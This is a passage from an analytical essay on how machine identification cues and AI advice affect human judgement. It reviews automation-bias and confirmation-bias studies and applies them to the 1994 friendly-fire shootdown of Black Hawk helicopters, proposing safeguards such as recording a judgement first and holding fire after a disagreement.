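Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to the pilots'. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each one belonged to the participant's own military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions said the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation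 was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They changed more often in the harder rounds and when they believed the adviser had been tested extensively. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those in the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

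More skilled participants were less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. This fits the idea that confident people discount advice, but it is also sensible, since someone who is usually right has less to gain from changing.

The experiment is a weak test of whether a machine verdict strengthens a mistaken belief, because most participants had little belief to strengthen. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing. The researchers also gave them no reason to expect an enemy, whereas the F-15 pilots' briefing and flow sheet had given the pilots one.

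### West Point cadets

The best recent evidence on military personnel comes from the same task. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

The cadets were better than the civilians at resisting wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, wrong AI advice led cadets to change to a wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

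Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training and their education in AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also right in 77% of their practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

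Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were far more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. That would strongly support the third step of the argument, but the 45% figure looks inflated. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds in total and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The researchers' count covers 516 trials, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Because they defined following the advice as switching to it, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept his answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

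The size of the 45% figure supports the same conclusion. If about half the advice was right, 45% of all trials would be about 90% of the trials with right advice. Cadets who were usually right would seldom have had to change an answer to follow right advice, so they cannot have actually rejected it in 90% of those trials. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how people respond to wrong advice, but little about how often they resist correct advice that contradicts them.

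The study gives no evidence about whether wrong advice reinforces a mistaken belief. The researchers measured changed answers, but a cadet who wrongly chose "enemy" and then saw a wrong "enemy" recommendation had no reason to change. The researchers did not report whether such advice made cadets more certain.

### Advice that matches a prior belief

Researchers in other fields have tested selective adherence directly. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* describes three experiments by a team that included the political scientist Madalina Busuioc. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the team found no automation bias. In the next experiment, the team varied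 the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It ran shortly after a scandal over public authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm, and the team suggests that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. If so, people can learn to resist selective adherence. But the result is equally consistent with a weaker effect among professionals than in the earlier samples. A social stereotype is also a different kind of belief from a pilot's inference that there are no friendly aircraft in an area.

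Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied psychologists who received AI recommendations on triage, the sorting of patients by need. The psychologists trusted and accepted a recommendation more when it matched their own judgement. Those who rated their expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement.

An expert can be right to trust an adviser more after it agrees with her, because her own answer is evidence of whether the adviser's is correct. Suppose she is right 80% of the time when choosing between two options, and does not know whether a new adviser is good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If she first thinks the two equally likely, one agreement should raise her estimate that the adviser is good from 50% to 60%, and one disagreement should instead lower it to 34%.

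This reasoning fails when her own judgement rests on false information, because she will then think an adviser reliable if it repeats her error and useless if it contradicts it. The reasoning is also much weaker once she knows the adviser's error rate. A pilot who has good figures for how often a cue is wrong about aircraft like the one in front of him cannot justify doubting the cue merely because he disagrees with it.

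### Pathologists and false confirmation

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an expert and an AI model make similar mistakes. Their 28 participants routinely worked with pathology samples, and most had at least 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a real AI model. For half the images in each round, a timer counted down from ten seconds.

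The researchers then selected the cases in which the expert's first estimate and AI-assisted estimate were both off by more than five percentage points. They compared those in which the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate with those in which it was further away.

| Measure | AI estimate close to the expert's first estimate | AI estimate further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's estimate in the final one | 0.60 | 0.43 |
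| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Expert's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when its output was close to their own mistaken view, and they were more confident afterwards. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly demonstrating reinforcement, because it measured confidence as well as answers and the participants had real expertise.

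The method probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers limited the first column, but not the second, to cases in which the expert, the AI and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. It is also hard to tell statistically which of two close estimates a person followed. Experts may have been more confident when they and the AI nearly agreed because those images were easier to judge. The difference in weights fits selective adherence, but its size is uncertain.

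Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke of physicians who judged the risk of recurring ear infections with AI advice. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, hardly any physicians revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. The AI's agreement did harm only if it stopped a physician from looking again. A count of errors cannot show how often that happened, because a physician who was already wrong might have made the same error without the AI.

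### When the machine suggests the belief

The order in which a computer lists possibilities can also influence experts. Police search fingerprint databases with software that returns a ranked list of similar prints, which an examiner compares with the print from the crime scene. Dror and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework, and changed where the true match appeared. Examiners were more likely to miss the true match when it was lower on the list. When they wrongly declared a match, they tended to choose a print near the top, sometimes when the true match was further down the same list.

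The software's ranking gave trained examiners an expectation that affected their ordinary work. They had no view about the print before the software produced its list, so this was not selective adherence. Similarly, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 apparently had no reason to suspect an anti-radiation missile until the symbol appeared. A cue that ranked "Hind" above "Black Hawk" could start a mistake as well as strengthen one. The fingerprint study is 14 years old and its software predates modern learned models, but the effect depends more on how people read a ranked list than on how the computer made it.

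### Evidence that advice helps

In most experiments, machine advice improves people's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI performed better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. This is the strongest evidence against the reinforcement argument that people mostly accept machine advice when it agrees with them and ignore it otherwise. People can only gain this much from advice if they often let it change their minds.

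However, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, as a pilot does between friendly and hostile. Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
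| Classifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI helped participants a lot, but they overruled it too often or in the wrong cases. On the birds, participants using the AI did better than either they or the AI did alone, which suggests that they could tell when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the experiments. When the person was more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

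The F-15 pilots' task in 1994 was more like the hotel review task. They could not reliably tell a Black Hawk with fuel tanks from a Hind, so they would have been poor at judging when a good classifier was wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone later used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (by 0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work and left out simple predictive models and classifiers, so their earlier analysis is the better guide to an identification cue.

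In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants relied too little on both. This under-reliance supports the claim that a pilot would discount a "friendly" verdict, but it counts against the claim that he would readily accept a "hostile" one.

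These averages don't show how an aid would affect a rare and terrible error. An aid could raise accuracy over thousands of ordinary identifications and still make matters worse in the few cases when a pilot has mistaken a friend for an enemy.

### When reinforcement outweighs correction

Those few cases can be examined separately. Suppose 100 pilots have each mistaken a friendly helicopter for an enemy, and each then receives a verdict. Let e be the chance that the machine repeats the pilot's mistake, and a the chance that a pilot gives way when it contradicts him. The machine reinforces the mistake in a share e of the cases and corrects it in a share a(1−e). Correction is more common only when

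a > e ÷ (1−e).

The table assumes that pilots defer to the machine in 40% of the cases where it contradicts them. The first two rows use the 10% error rate for each of the two observers in the earlier example.

| How the machine's errors relate to the pilot's | Mistakes reinforced | Mistakes corrected | Contradictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (e = 10%) | 10 | 36 | 54 |
| Correlation of 0.5 (e = 55%) | 55 | 18 | 27 |
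| The machine always repeats the pilot's error (e = 100%) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the errors are independent, corrections outnumber reinforcements as long as the pilots accept more than about one contradiction in nine. The experiments suggest that people accept contradictions more often than that. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed 23% of all their answers after advice, even though much of the advice must have agreed with them. Once e reaches 50%, however, corrections cannot outnumber reinforcements even if the pilots accept every contradiction.

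The reinforcement argument is therefore strong only for machine verdicts that rely on the same sources as the pilot. The choice of inputs affects the outcome more than human psychology does. A rotor classifier could correct more mistakes than it reinforced even if pilots were quite stubborn, but a cue based on the tasking order and missing IFF replies would reinforce the mistake even in an unbiased pilot.

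Counting cases still leaves out how much each one matters. Reinforcing a mistaken belief causes a death only if the pilot would otherwise have held fire or looked again. In 1994 both pilots fired without a machine verdict to reinforce their mistake, so a wrong "hostile" verdict could hardly have made the outcome worse, and a correct "friendly" one might have prevented it. A wrong verdict is dangerous mainly when the pilot is more careful. In the earlier example, a wrong "Hind" verdict took the uninformed pilot from 38:1 past the 100:1 threshold.

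A pilot can also do harm by partly discounting a correct verdict. If he gives "Black Hawk" a likelihood ratio of 1:3 when the correct ratio is 1:9, his odds fall from 38:1 to about 13:1 instead of 4.2:1. A pilot willing to fire at 10:1 would still shoot.

### How far the participants resemble a fighter pilot

The time limits in these experiments were realistic. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft, which is longer than the lead pilot's look of three or four seconds but still a hurried judgement. Little else resembled the shootdown. Nobody in the experiments was flying, in danger or about to kill anyone, and participants who made a mistake lost almost nothing. The cadets received extra credit worth 0.1% of a course for taking part.

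Expertise probably makes selective adherence more likely and automation bias less likely. The people who were best at identifying aircraft changed their answers least, the psychologists who thought themselves most expert were the most sceptical of contrary advice, and the cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. A fighter pilot has good reason to trust his eyes, so he would probably be less gullible than an online participant but also harder to talk out of a mistake. Experts can still show automation bias, though. Rosbach and colleagues mention a study in which pathologists let through many false labels that researchers had planted among an AI's suggestions.

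Time pressure may have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, it raised average reliance on the AI from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. How closely experts followed the AI also depended slightly less on how close its advice was to their first view. The researchers interpret this as automation bias displacing confirmation bias, but the second finding may only reflect the first, since anyone who relies more on the machine will depend less on their own first view. In studies without AI, criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, while software testers showed no significant change.

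A pilot's experience with the machine would also matter, but the experiments were too short to test its effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A pilot who had seen a cue succeed for months might stop checking it, even when it was identifying a helicopter with unfamiliar fuel tanks. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, noted that little research had yet examined automation bias in workplaces that use modern AI.

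The aircraft experiments also do not show how people interpret the absence of a cue from a machine. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because a machine gave no alert. A pilot whose display usually flags friendly aircraft might treat a blank display as a sign of an enemy, as pilots can do with a missing IFF reply.

In a direct test, researchers would give trained pilots a false briefing that no friendly aircraft were present, show them a friendly helicopter for a few seconds, and then give some of them a correct machine verdict, some a wrong one and some none. They would record how sure the pilots were before and after, whether they asked for more information and whether they fired. None of the experiments described here combined all these elements, so estimates of a, the share of contradictions a fighter pilot would accept, are based on people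 doing safer and easier tasks.

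## How a cue can interrupt a mistaken belief

A cue can prevent a shootdown by making a pilot doubt his identification enough to check it again, even if it doesn't convince him that he is wrong. In 1994 the lead pilot could have made another pass or called the Airborne Command Element, the officer on the AWACS who could stop an attack. Four conditions have to hold for a cue to work this way, and each has failed in a shootdown described earlier.

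| Condition | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| The cue's errors are independent of the pilot's | The Patriot crew in 2003 treated a missing IFF reply as support for a symbol that already depended on it |
| The cue arrives while the decision can still change | In 1994 the lead pilot had probably announced his attack before the wingman answered |
| The pilot notices the disagreement | The captain of the Vincennes never learned that the airliner was climbing |
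| The disagreement has a consequence | The lead pilot's brief Mode IV reply led to more interrogations but did not stop the attack |

All four conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a cue contradicts a mistaken pilot 90% of the time, and each later condition holds in 90% of the cases that reach it. The cue then interrupts 0.9⁴, or 66%, of his mistakes. If he notices only 20% of the contradictions, that falls to 15%. A perfect classifier would raise it only to 16%, while a display that made him notice 90% of the contradictions would bring it back to 66%.

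### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

One way to protect a person's judgement is to have him record it before he sees the machine's output. He then cannot copy the machine, and software can detect a disagreement that he might overlook. In 1994 the lead pilot would have recorded "Hind" and the wingman, if his testimony is accurate, "unknown".

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI model's answers beside the image from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

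| Measure | AI shown at once | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that a finding was present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a critical finding that they saw and the AI did not flag | 22% | 9% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

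Recording a judgement first added no measurable time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. It made the radiologists slightly less likely to repeat the AI's errors, but they then revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. That is equivalent to 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI, which was more accurate overall than either group. They also seemed less inclined to consult a colleague when they disagreed with the AI, and for a mistaken pilot, consulting someone could matter most. With so few radiologists, some of these differences may be due to chance.

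The 5% figure is discouraging. By the formula in the previous section, if a pilot gave way to only 5% of contradictions, a cue would have to repeat his mistakes less than about 5% of the time to correct more of them than it reinforced. The comparison with radiologists is rough, because they were right in some of the disagreements and had no reason to give way in those.

Laypeople resisted bad advice much less. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

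When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants with these designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. But people who worked without AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the designs removed only part of the harm. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their result does not show that answering first is better than waiting.

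A fighter pilot is probably more like the radiologists than the laypeople. Recording his judgement would help protect it from a wrong cue, but would not make him accept a correct one. Software could still compare the recorded judgement with the cue and trigger a further check, whether or not the cue had persuaded him.

Under time pressure, it matters more whether people see advice before or after making their own judgement. In an experiment reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Those working against a countdown answered faster, but followed wrong advice more, when they saw the advice before giving their own answer. Participants without a countdown did not show this difference. A pilot in a hurry would therefore save time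 by seeing the cue first, but would be more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

Swaroop and colleagues also found that people's overreliance on the AI in the first half of the session predicted their overreliance in the second. Participants who seldom overrelied did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone, but those who often overrelied did not. If pilots differ in the same way, simulator training could identify those who need to record a judgement first. But the participants were solving puzzles on a screen and faced no danger.

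### Withholding the expectation until someone has read the evidence

Forensic examiners have a similar problem when they know too much about a case before looking at the evidence. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review by Cooper and Meterko in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showed the influence of confirmation bias.

One remedy is linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners receive information in a fixed order. Under the rules set out in *Biased and Biasing* (2025), examiners start with the evidence itself, before they learn about a suspect or a theory of the crime. They then receive other information, with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing items first. A detective, for example, should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. The FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this approach after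 wrongly matching a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general had found that circular reasoning contributed to the error.

A combat identification system could follow the same order:

1. The classifier analyses the radar or camera signal without access to the flight schedule, the IFF result or anyone's report, and the software records its answer.
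2. The software adds the IFF result and any track showing where the aircraft came from.
3. It adds the flight schedule and the pilots' own identifications last.

Because the pilot read the flow sheet before take-off, only a second person can work this way. An analyst on the ground could receive the image without the label "Hind", or a lead pilot could ask his wingman to identify the helicopter type without suggesting one. Information should be withheld only from the person reading the signal. Anyone who knows that friendly helicopters are in the area should tell the pilots immediately.

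A machine's output can also bias the person who reads the evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, all innocent. When the researchers gave the matches random similarity scores and said the facial recognition system had produced them, participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal. Randomly assigned information about past crimes had a similar effect. In the task with machine scores, 74% of participants identified an innocent person as the criminal, compared with 57% in the task with past crimes. Those totals include mistakes that people would have made anyway, so they do not measure the size of the bias. Still, the findings suggest that an analyst should examine an image before seeing the classifier's score.

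Some forensic examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who used a mathematical model of forensic decisions. He found that irrelevant information can lead an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

The same problem can affect a classifier. Suppose it gives each helicopter a score that varies with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for Black Hawks and 2 for Hinds. If it labels every helicopter scoring above 1 a Hind, it detects 84% of Hinds and mislabels 16% of Black Hawks, so a "Hind" label has a likelihood ratio of 5.3. If engineers lower the cut-off to 0 because of intelligence that Hinds are likely, it detects 98% of Hinds but mislabels half the Black Hawks, and the likelihood ratio falls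 to 2. A pilot who has heard the same intelligence would then count it twice, once in his own expectation and once in the cue.

The objection is right that context belongs in the final decision, since a pilot who ignored a reliable flight schedule would make more mistakes. But he should combine the schedule with a reading that did not already depend on it. The forensic research is good evidence that context distorts readings, but weaker evidence of how many errors a fixed order would prevent, especially in a cockpit.

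### Alerts that appear only after disagreement

A machine can also alert a person only when his judgement conflicts with its classification. It then never confirms his mistake with an explicit "hostile" verdict. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the large-scale use of such an alert by radiologists in Germany. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened for breast cancer at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and at least one of them used the AI software for 260,739 women.

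The radiologist first reads the images without the AI's help. If he judges them normal but the AI classifies them as highly suspicious, an alert called the "safety net" appears and marks the suspicious area. He then has to accept or reject the alert. Accepting it sends the case to a meeting of radiologists, who decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
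| The AI's rating was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had judged the images normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

The radiologists in the German study accepted 48% of the alerts, although only about one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The veterinary radiologists changed their minds in only about 5% of disagreements. The format of the alert may explain part of this gap, but not all of it, because the studies differ in many other ways. The German system raised only its most confident disagreements, showed radiologists where to look and required a response. Accepting an alert also committed the radiologist only to another examination by colleagues. A pilot might likewise accept "look again" more readily than "you are wrong, this is a Black Hawk".

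Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. Some might have been found anyway, since a second radiologist also read the images. Sixty-one of the cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and some cancers of that kind might never have caused harm. Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI. The study was not a randomised trial, and the software also tagged examinations as normal, so the alert alone does not account for the difference.

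The German results only partly answer the objection that a pilot would dismiss an alert as the lead pilot in 1994 dismissed the Mode IV reply. They suggest that experts will often take an alert seriously, but they cannot show how often experts reject correct ones, because nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. Some radiologists also avoided the alerts. They used the AI software to read examinations tagged as normal and other software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom feature. A pilot might similarly switch off a cue that interfered with his work.

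Alerts do not always help. According to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), older computer-aided detection systems for mammography increased recalls, biopsies and reading times without finding more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of later systems, found that some programmes recalled more women with AI and others recalled fewer. The difference seemed to depend on where staff set the threshold and how they settled disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

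A threshold that works in testing may also be wrong in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google tried its mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites, the cases differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibration. An air force that moved a cue to a region with different aircraft could face the same problem, and might have too few encounters there to find the right setting.

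### What silence from the machine would mean

A pilot who believes an aircraft is an enemy might also treat the lack of an alert as confirmation. Suppose that, when the cue has a clear signal, it alerts 90% of pilots who have mistaken a friend for an enemy and 10% of those who have correctly identified an enemy. Silence is then nine times as likely with an enemy as with a friend. But if mountains block the signal half the time, the cue will be silent in 55% of encounters with friends and 95% of encounters with enemies, which makes silence only about 1.7 times as likely with an enemy.

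A pilot who started at 38:1 and did not know about the blocked signals would raise his odds to 342:1, when the correct figure would be about 66:1. Only 342:1 passes the 100:1 threshold used earlier. The absence of an alert meant to interrupt mistakes could then encourage one. The display should therefore distinguish "no disagreement" from "no usable reading".

### Whether a pilot has time

The most obvious objection to all these designs is that a pilot in combat has no time for a second look, and in some cases the objection is strong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the captain of the Vincennes had less than that for his final decision.

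The objection that a cue would take too long to consider is weak for the 1994 shootdown. Officials told GAO that the helicopters threatened neither the F-15s nor other coalition aircraft. German radiologists working with AI took a median of 99 seconds over examinations that qualified for an alert, compared with 30 seconds when the AI gave no opinion. The extra time may partly reflect harder images, but even a delay of 99 seconds would have fitted into the two minutes between the lead pilot's pass and his missile launch. A cue based on the radar signal might have been ready before the pass, because his radar had detected the contact about six minutes before it.

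Designers can also save time by asking the pilot for a one-word identification, such as "Hind" or "unknown", which the software can compare with the cue immediately. Most of the delay comes from the check that follows when the two disagree.

### Holding fire after a disagreement

A commander could make that check compulsory with a rule that, when a pilot and the cue disagree, the pilot may not fire until new evidence resolves the disagreement. The main weakness of an alert is that a confident pilot can explain it away. Under this rule, he would still have to wait even if he thought the cue was faulty.

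Civilian agencies have used similar rules. Fogliato and colleagues describe a child welfare hotline where staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call about a child whom officials consider at high risk. They suggest that radiologists could need a colleague's opinion before overruling an AI on a critical finding. In 1994 the Airborne Command Element could have filled the supervisor's role. He was the "eyes and ears" of the air component's Director of Operations in the zone, according to GAO, and he was aboard the same aircraft as several people who knew about the Black Hawks.

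The rule would also delay some attacks on real enemies. If pilots are ready to fire in 390 encounters at odds of 38:1, 380 of the targets are hostile and ten are friendly. A cue that is right 90% of the time for both friendly and hostile aircraft would contradict the pilot in nine of the friendly encounters and 38 of the hostile ones, so about four in five alerts would be wrong. Whether the rule is still worth having depends on how much harm the delays would do.

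| | Helicopter that threatens nobody | Possible missile approaching a battery |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one wrongful kill, if letting one enemy through counts as 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Share of delayed enemies that get through | 25% | 90% |
| Harm avoided by sparing nine friends | 900 | 9 |
| Harm caused by delaying 38 attacks | 9.5 | 34 |

The figures are invented, and they assume that the further check always recognises a friend. If it did so only half the time, the rule would still be worthwhile for the helicopter, avoiding 450 units of harm and causing 9.5. For the missile, the rule does more harm than good in either case. A battery would need a much shorter hold, a more accurate cue or an exception for self-defence.

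Waiting five minutes would have done little harm in 1994, even if the helicopters had been Hinds. A helicopter at 130 knots flies about 11 nautical miles in that time, and an F-15 at 450 knots covers that distance in about a minute and a half. The pilots could also have stayed overhead to track the helicopters, though with some risk of losing them among the mountains.

An enemy who learned which signals cause a disagreement could also exploit the rule by imitating them to gain time. The hold should therefore end when the pilot gets evidence that settles the question, or when the target attacks.

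That evidence has to come from a different source than the original mistake. In 1994, a hold would have achieved little if the lead pilot could end it after one more IFF interrogation went unanswered. A slower pass from the side could have revealed the flags on the helicopters' doors. If the F-15 pilots had switched their radios to the ordinary setting and called on the helicopters' frequency, the crews might have answered.

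Pilots would also have to obey the rule. A week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had ignored several calls to stop an engagement. Software could enforce a hold by blocking the missile launch, but a faulty cue could then leave a pilot defenceless. It would be safer to let the pilot override the hold in self-defence if he first told the command element what threat he faced. The lead pilot in 1994 did not feel threatened, so he would have had trouble naming a threat to justify an override.
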